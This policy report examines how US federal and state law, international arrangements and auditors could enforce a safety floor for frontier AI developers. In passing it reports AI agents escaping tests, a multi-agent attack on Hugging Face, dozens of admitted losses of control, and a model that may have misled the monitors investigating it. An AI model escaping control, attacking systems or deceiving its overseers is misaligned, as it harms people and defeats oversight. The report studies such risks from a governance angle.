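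Insurers could raise a developer's premium when a verifier's audit reveals a weakness. The developer would then have a financial reason to fix it, even where the law only requires a reply. Insurers could use government test results the same way, though they might not be allowed to see classified ones.

Liability can discourage incident reporting, because a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to write down as little as possible. Congress could bar victims from using an incident report as evidence but still let them sue and demand the underlying records. The company would then gain little by not reporting, and would still owe damages for harm its model caused.

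## How could one floor bind developers in different states and countries?

Congress could set a safety floor for every American developer with one law. The main dispute is whether states could still set stricter rules. No legislature covers both the United States and China, so an international floor would depend on governments copying each other's rules, accepting each other's tests, cutting off access to customers or chips, or signing a treaty. In late 2026 the two countries agreed to talk about AI but did not agree on any duty for developers.

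### Ceilings and floors in Congress

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also stop states from legislating on a subject. This is called *pre-emption*. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, that rule would override California's 15-day deadline whether it was a floor or a ceiling. A state could require reports within 24 hours only if the federal rule was a floor.

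Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed something close to a ceiling on state regulation. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have pre-empted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft would have turned the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also have overridden a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI. The draft drew objections from progressives in Trahan's own state, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

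The pre-emption would have ended after three years, to make Congress return to the subject. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the developers' duties would have lapsed then too, leaving no federal floor unless Congress renewed them.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) focuses more on timing. The draft relied on testing methods and certified assessors that would take years to develop, so Congress could remove the state rules long before the federal ones worked.

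The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, is narrower. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft.

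The word "new" is ambiguous. The sponsors' summary says the clause targets statutes like SB 53, which suggests that existing duties would end. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* takes it to mean that the federal framework would override new state laws. On that reading, California could keep SB 53, but New York's new office could not add reporting requirements. A court might also have to decide whether Illinois's audit duty is new, since the state enacted it in July 2026 but it starts only in 2028.

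The difference matters most in the first year. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the pre-emption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the federal audit market would take years to set up. Federal safety frameworks would not be due until a year after the act became law. If the clause removed existing state duties, California's largest developers could spend that year with no legal duty to follow a framework. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

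On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would turn the clause into a floor and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not published the full text. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) | Trahan's outline (November) |
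|---|---|---|---|
| State rules that give way | Those that specifically regulate AI model development | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Those less protective than the federal law |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Full text not published |
| Could a state require incident reports within 24 hours? | Probably not for three years | No | Yes |

With a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, a state might cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations and cap fines at $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act covers only models above 10^26, but its fines can reach $1 million a day. The state law would cover more models but have lighter penalties, so a judge who compared the two laws as a whole could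 find either one more protective. Congress could avoid that by telling courts to compare the laws duty by duty, which would keep both the state's wider coverage and the federal fines for models that both laws cover.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a bill that would set a floor. But a floor would need Republican votes in the Senate, and the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

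### One national rule or many state ones?

Companies that sell in every state would like one set of duties. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they would need to do it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) also reports Schruers's argument that small firms may leave states where compliance is too hard.

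The association's economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws, because most of the 131 laws concern other uses of AI and a frontier developer can already meet the three state frontier laws with much the same paperwork.

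The argument for a national rule is stronger for catastrophic risk. A model trained in California can cause damage in Ohio, and Ohio has no way to inspect the laboratory. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Federal legislation could also protect developers from arbitrary treatment. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticises the government for using powers not designed for frontier AI without giving the company due process.

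The case for letting states experiment is that Congress hasn't acted and can learn from states that have. Illinois made audits compulsory after California had left them out, and New York cut the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act borrowed both. States also learn faster when they can amend their laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. But the three frontier laws are so alike that they test few alternatives, and none requires licensing or a shutdown mechanism.

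States can also help enforce a uniform federal rule. Both federal bills would let state attorneys general sue. That would matter if a future administration depended on a developer's models and declined to act against it.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

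The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its review of onerous laws by 11 March 2026, but in late April Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it as due. By then the government had found its first target, a 2024 Colorado law on AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended differences between groups but exempts discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but doesn't mention the task force, so it is unclear whether this was the task force's case.

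xAI, the federal government and Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, then jointly asked for a pause. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which a magistrate judge entered on 27 April, deals with their agreement to suspend the deadlines and temporarily stay enforcement. Colorado would not enforce the law until the court ruled on a request from xAI to block it, and violations up to 14 days after that ruling would go unpunished, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Because the state had agreed to the stay, it was not a finding that the law was unconstitutional. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter law that mainly requires companies to give notice.

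The case is a weak precedent against SB 53. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and doesn't require companies to treat racial groups or the sexes differently, so the equal-protection argument would be hard to apply. The government could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were outside California.

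Political pressure has had a more direct effect on frontier rules. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law.

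The Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). MeriTalk reports that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases and absorb the department's "prior AI Task Force". If that means the litigation task force, challenging state laws would be only part of the new task force's work.

### Matching national laws, and the lesson of banking

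Each home country could pass similar rules for its own developers without a formal agreement. The United States and China would both have to do so, because they control most of the computing power behind frontier AI. Britain and France would matter less. Governments could read each other's laws but could not see whether officials enforced them, so they would learn of cheating mainly through leaks, whistleblowers or accidents.

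Bank regulators have used a common floor across countries since 1988. That year the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The agreement has legal force in a country only once that country writes it into law. More than 100 countries did so, partly because the United States and Britain had first agreed a joint standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks.

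The Basel Committee's common minimum for bank capital survived, and large banks hold much more capital today than before the 2008 crisis. But countries and banks applied it unevenly. Later versions let large banks estimate their own risks, and when the committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical assets in 2013, their estimates differed enough to move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. In 2014 the committee rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU suffered no penalty. The EU and Britain have since postponed parts of the latest package because the United States had not adopted them.

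Safety frameworks for AI would probably suffer more from this problem. Bank supervisors at least agree on what capital is, while two AI companies may use different tests and limits for the same danger. If the United States stayed out, the Basel experience suggests that other countries would delay costly rules rather than let American companies gain an advantage. They would be more likely to keep cheap rules, such as incident reporting.

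### Recognising each other's tests, and the lesson of aviation

Under *mutual recognition*, a country accepts a test or audit that another country has carried out. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, after each checked that the other's inspectors were competent. If countries did the same for AI, a developer could have its model tested for biological-weapons risk once instead of once in each market.

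Two or three countries with capable testers could start such a scheme, and others could join later. A member could detect cheating by repeating some tests and comparing the results. A country that stayed out would lose little except convenience, since its developers would have to take a separate test in each market. Recognition saves companies money when several countries already require a test, but it doesn't make any country require one.

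International aviation shows how to check regulators. Since 1999 the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, has audited how well governments supervise aviation and published summaries of the results. The agency can't ground an airline, but countries that receive the airline's flights can restrict it. The United States runs its own assessments of foreign regulators, and if one fails, airlines from that country can't add routes to American cities. Mexico failed in May 2021 and did not recover its rating until September 2023. The restriction was costly for Mexican airlines, which gave the government a reason to fix its supervision.

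The system works less well when the failing regulator belongs to the most powerful country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's employees, and other countries largely relied on its judgment. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft after the second crash. The United States did so two days later, after most other regulators had. Europe carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again.

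A host country that recognises American or Chinese AI tests should therefore keep the right to repeat them. It would also need enough experts to use that right.

### Conditions on markets and chips

Countries where developers sell their models can make the floor a condition of sale, either alone, as the EU does, or as a group. They could detect cheating by testing the models on sale and requiring audit reports. If a developer's home country stayed out, the developer would still have to meet the conditions to sell in those markets, but they wouldn't apply to models it used only internally.

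Governments that control the chip supply have leverage over the training of AI models as well as their sale. Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips in the United States, Taiwan manufactures them, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. These governments could allow chip sales only to developers that accept the floor for all their models, including those used only internally.

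Regulators would have to watch for smuggling and for companies that rent chips abroad. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China, and on six other companies. Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign cloud providers verify where its chips are.

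Current American export controls, however, restrict chip sales to China to protect a technological and military lead, not to promote safety. A Chinese laboratory can't get more chips by adopting better safeguards. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The United States could then no longer offer China those chips in return for safety rules.

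Chip conditions also depend on the United States applying them to its own companies. Taiwan and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off American developers, because both rely on the United States for their security. If China refused the terms, its developers would at first have fewer or weaker chips. But China would also have more reason to build its own supply, and the conditions would lose leverage as that supply grew.

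### A treaty with inspectors

A treaty could require every member to let foreign or international inspectors into its largest data centres. It would cover most frontier training only if the United States and China joined. Other countries with large data centres would eventually have to join too, or developers could train there instead.

Very large training runs would be the easiest for inspectors to catch. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days, one chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from power companies or satellite imaging.

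Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking would have needed only about 1,400 such chips and 2 megawatts over the same period, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. An ordinary industrial building could hold that many chips. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors would have to rely more on chip registers and whistleblowers. They might also find a data centre but not learn what it was computing, unless the treaty let them examine its computations.

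A ban without inspection can fail completely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its bioweapons programme after joining.

Treaties also have to deal with countries that stay out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. A similar condition in an AI treaty could keep members from restraining themselves while a rival went ahead, but it would also let either the United States or China block the whole agreement. In the United States, ratification would take two thirds of the Senate.

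### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026 alongside their trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a state-media report, called the consultations candid and constructive. Days later, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

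The channel could be useful even without common rules. If an American developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt call from US officials could prevent that mistake. But they can share only what they know, and federal law doesn't yet require developers to report such escapes.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no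 written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither country therefore has a text to hold the other to, and the agreement would bind armed forces, not AI companies. Sharing test methods is more relevant to a floor, because mutual recognition would require the two countries to understand each other's tests.

The United Nations has a wider membership but less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence on civilian AI and can't prescribe policy. Neither body can inspect a developer or order it to do anything.

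At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That makes a treaty with inspectors very unlikely while he is president, but shared testing and incident reports are still possible. Nothing the two governments have announced would provide the verification that Anthropic and OpenAI require for any joint pause.

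## Who would check compliance?

No existing body could check frontier developers' compliance well on its own. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but can't make a company do anything. The US government's testing centre is small, has no power over companies and no longer publishes its results. Private auditors could fill the staffing gap, but evidence from other industries suggests they are unreliable when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

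### Five tests for a monitoring body

A body that checks compliance needs

- access to the developer's models and internal records;
- enough technical skill to tell a good safety test from a poor one;
- independence from the developer, and from politicians who want a particular answer;
- power to act on what it finds, or a reliable way to hand its findings to someone who has that power;
- a duty to publish, so that the public can judge the monitor as well as the developer.

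Whoever checks compliance needs deeper access to AI agents than to chatbots. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only the full record of its steps would show the mistake.

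| | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Power to act | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary agreements | Strong but very small team | Weak; staff report informally to the White House | None | None; its reports stopped in June 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary agreements | Strong, with over three times CAISSI's staff | Part of a government department | None | None, though it publishes some results |
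| AI Office (EU) | Can demand documents and access to models | About 35 enforcement staff, plus outside experts | Part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade | Can fine developers and withdraw models | No general duty to publish test results |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Mainly emergency management | Answers to the governor | None over models | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
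| Attorney General (California) | Can issue subpoenas | Mainly legal | Elected separately from the governor | Can sue for fines and court orders | Anonymised yearly summary of whistleblower reports from 2027 |

### The American testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, was later renamed CAISI, and took its current name in 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks the unit received in June 2025, which include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. But the unit must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it is partly an advocate for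 the companies it tests.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

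A mature safety regulator is much bigger than CAISSI. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a budget of roughly $940 million and 2,800 staff to oversee 94 commercial reactors and other users of nuclear material, and it recovered most of the money in fees from the industry. CAISSI's appropriation is about 1 per cent of that budget. The two aren't directly comparable, because the commission, unlike CAISSI, also writes rules and issues licences. Still, continuous inspection of even a few frontier developers would cost far more than CAISSI has.

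TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. That is 4 per cent of CAISSI's yearly appropriation, not counting salaries. At the same cost per investigation, looking into all 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to would have cost $32 million. Most of them were probably simpler than an attack by hundreds of agents, but CAISSI couldn't have paid for even half of them at that price.

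In June a House committee voted unanimously to give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed authorising $100 million and removing a cap on technical experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs both. The centre kept some skilled staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, so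 outsiders can no longer see what its staff find.

### Could the White House make CAISSI stronger?

In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

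The best argument for the move is that officials can ignore CAISSI where it is now. CAISSI seems to have tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. Specialists who work beside those officials might have more say in the next decision. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some observers hope it will bring CAISSI more money.

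Britain's example gives some support to this argument. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer describes the institute as more influential across government than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers.

Critics fear that officials would change or bury findings that embarrass the industry, and the record so far gives that fear some support. According to the report that CNA relayed, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISSI six months earlier, and during roughly that period the centre lost two leaders and stopped publishing. White House involvement hasn't yet brought visible benefits, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused the decline.

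To get some of the benefits of closeness while limiting the danger, Congress could let the White House see each result first but require CAISSI to publish an unclassified summary within, say, 30 days. Without that requirement, the public can't tell whether a model passed its tests or failed and officials withheld the result.

### The British and European testers

Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose what to report and some of CAISSI's findings may be secret, but it suggests that a larger budget buys more useful tests.

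The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but one advocate counted only about 35 enforcement staff there. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in total, many of whom work on research funding and other policy.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission established on 1 June 2026, can help check compliance. If the panel thinks a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a *qualified alert*, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The panel could therefore put a danger on record even when trade talks made officials reluctant to look for one, although the Commission would still decide how to respond.

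The panel's membership rules favour political balance over experience with American companies. TNW reports that at least 80 per cent of members must come from the EU or a few neighbouring countries. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from the rest of the world, where developers train nearly all frontier models.

### California's two monitors

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General enforces SB 53. Either can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

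The emergency office knows how to coordinate a wildfire response, but AI incident reports require different judgments. If a report describes a model misleading its monitors during a routine task, someone has to decide whether that is a minor fault or an early sign of something worse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, along with which companies the law should cover and how detailed a safety framework must be. A developer that faces no consequences for a vague framework in the first year will have little reason to write a better one in the second.

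Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined the emergency office, Anthropic or OpenAI, which suggests that regulators and developers draw on the same small pool of experts. A regulator would struggle to find skilled staff if it refused to hire anyone with ties to developers, but it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest if it hired freely from them.

The Attorney General has more power to obtain information, but using it takes time. In his complaint against OpenAI, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a company holds back documents, the state has to ask a judge to order their release, and the company can keep training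 new models in the meantime.

### California's rules for private auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to create a market in trustworthy AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher status, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

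Neither SB 813 nor SB 53 requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to use a verification organisation, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, as the California State Assembly analysis records.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free of the audited company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each organisation will report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 doesn't require it to publish its findings on a particular company.

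AB 1405 requires auditors to sign and date their reports and bars them from negotiating for a job with a company while they audit it, according to a CalMatters summary. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives an agency estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. California may therefore spend almost as much on tracking auditors as the federal government spends on CAISI.

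Legislators also removed a feature that could have weakened the audits. In early versions of SB 813, certification by an approved private body would have protected a developer against some lawsuits, giving developers a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as proof of care.

### When the company pays the auditor

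SB 813 lets a company pay for its own assessment at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop the company from hiring a different assessor the next year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told California senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

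A small calculation shows when that pressure wins. Suppose an auditor has k equally valuable clients and finds a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, that client leaves with probability d. If it hides the fault, the state discovers this with probability p and takes away its licence, so it loses all k clients. An auditor that cares only about income will be honest if

p × k > d.

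If an honest report drives the client away half the time, an auditor with five clients will be honest when the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent, while an auditor with one client needs a chance above 50 per cent. This is worrying for AI because there are few large frontier developers, and a specialist auditor may depend heavily on one of them. But if the state assigns auditors and the company can't replace them, an honest report can't drive the client away, and even a small chance of discovery is enough to keep the auditor honest.

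A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this kind of reform. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many factories to have their pollution audited each year, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes:

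1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the rules mattered more than who the auditors were.

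The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The overall improvement was modest, but the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report, cut their pollution the most.

The experiment is good evidence against letting companies choose their auditors, but weaker evidence for any one remedy, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together. Another limit is that the factories responded because the regulator could punish serious polluters, and no American authority yet has that power over most AI models that are dangerous. AI tests are also harder to check. A technician can check a smoke reading by taking another one, but two skilled teams can test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous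 it is. Repeat tests would still catch an auditor who skipped the work or invented the results.

More inspections don't automatically help. In another experiment, run in Gujarat over the same period, the same four researchers helped the regulator roughly double its inspections of randomly chosen factories, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator had already been using its judgment to visit the worst polluters. An AI regulator with few staff would do better to follow up suspicious audit reports than to visit every developer equally often.

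The expert panel that Newsom convened recommended in November that California license verification organisations and consider having officials assign them to developers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the organisations would send unredacted findings to regulators. The legislature would still have to pass these proposals.

### Evaluators inside the company

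In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Unlike someone who visits once a year, an embedded evaluator can read internal messages, watch tests as they happen and ask engineers why they ignored a warning. But, as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit the evaluators' access or dismiss them.

Anthropic has proposed some protections for such evaluators. Its framework, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would let evaluators with no financial interest in a developer see that developer's unredacted risk report and test its most capable models. They could publish criticism as long as they didn't disclose trade secrets or other confidential information. But the developer would still choose the evaluator.

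METR's inquiry into the July attack shows how much even a respected outsider can depend on the company it is investigating. OpenAI gave METR computing credits, and METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents, because people couldn't have read them all in six days. A version of that model had taken part in the attack. TNW reports that the investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. An evaluator with its own computers and another developer's model would have had less reason to worry about this.

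Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when insiders check on a regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers certify some of their employers' work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software much more power to push the nose down, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. That software contributed to both of the MAX's fatal crashes.

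The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew the aircraft well and had excellent access, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later published, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees and forbids the company from interfering with their work.

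The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, since developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

Nuclear inspectors work on site without depending on the company they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own employees at each American nuclear power plant and normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An evaluator inside an AI company could work the same way if a regulator or an industry-wide fund paid the salary and only the regulator could end the assignment.

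### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. They can also serve as a check on other monitors, for example by revealing that a company misled its auditor. But regulators can't count on a whistleblower coming forward when needed, and an employee who sees only one part of a project may misjudge it.

SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on safety. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. That would matter because people with serious concerns sometimes resign before they speak. After an Anthropic engineer resigned and spoke out in September, President Trump made several changes to AI policy, the Associated Press reports.

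Whistleblower protection may not be enough to persuade someone who owns valuable shares in the company to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty when it exceeds $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward. Even a reward of 30 per cent of its maximum fine would be only $300,000 per violation, which could be far less than a senior engineer stood to lose.

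### Who would do what after an incident

Suppose a frontier model escapes from a test in California and disables a hospital's computers, and the delay in treatment seriously harms a patient. SB 53 clearly covers this case, because the developer lost control of a model and somebody was injured. The table compares current arrangements with one workable alternative, which combines some of the November proposals with lessons from Gujarat and aviation.

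| Job | Who does it now | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The same office, within 48 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Investigate | The Attorney General, if he chooses to | A licensed verifier that the state assigns, for technical causes; the Attorney General, for breaches of the law |
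| Order a change | A judge, if the Attorney General sues | State officials for an emergency stop; a judge for lasting changes |
| Tell the public | The company, if it wishes; the Office of Emergency Services, in an anonymised yearly summary | The Office of Emergency Services, within 30 days, by name |

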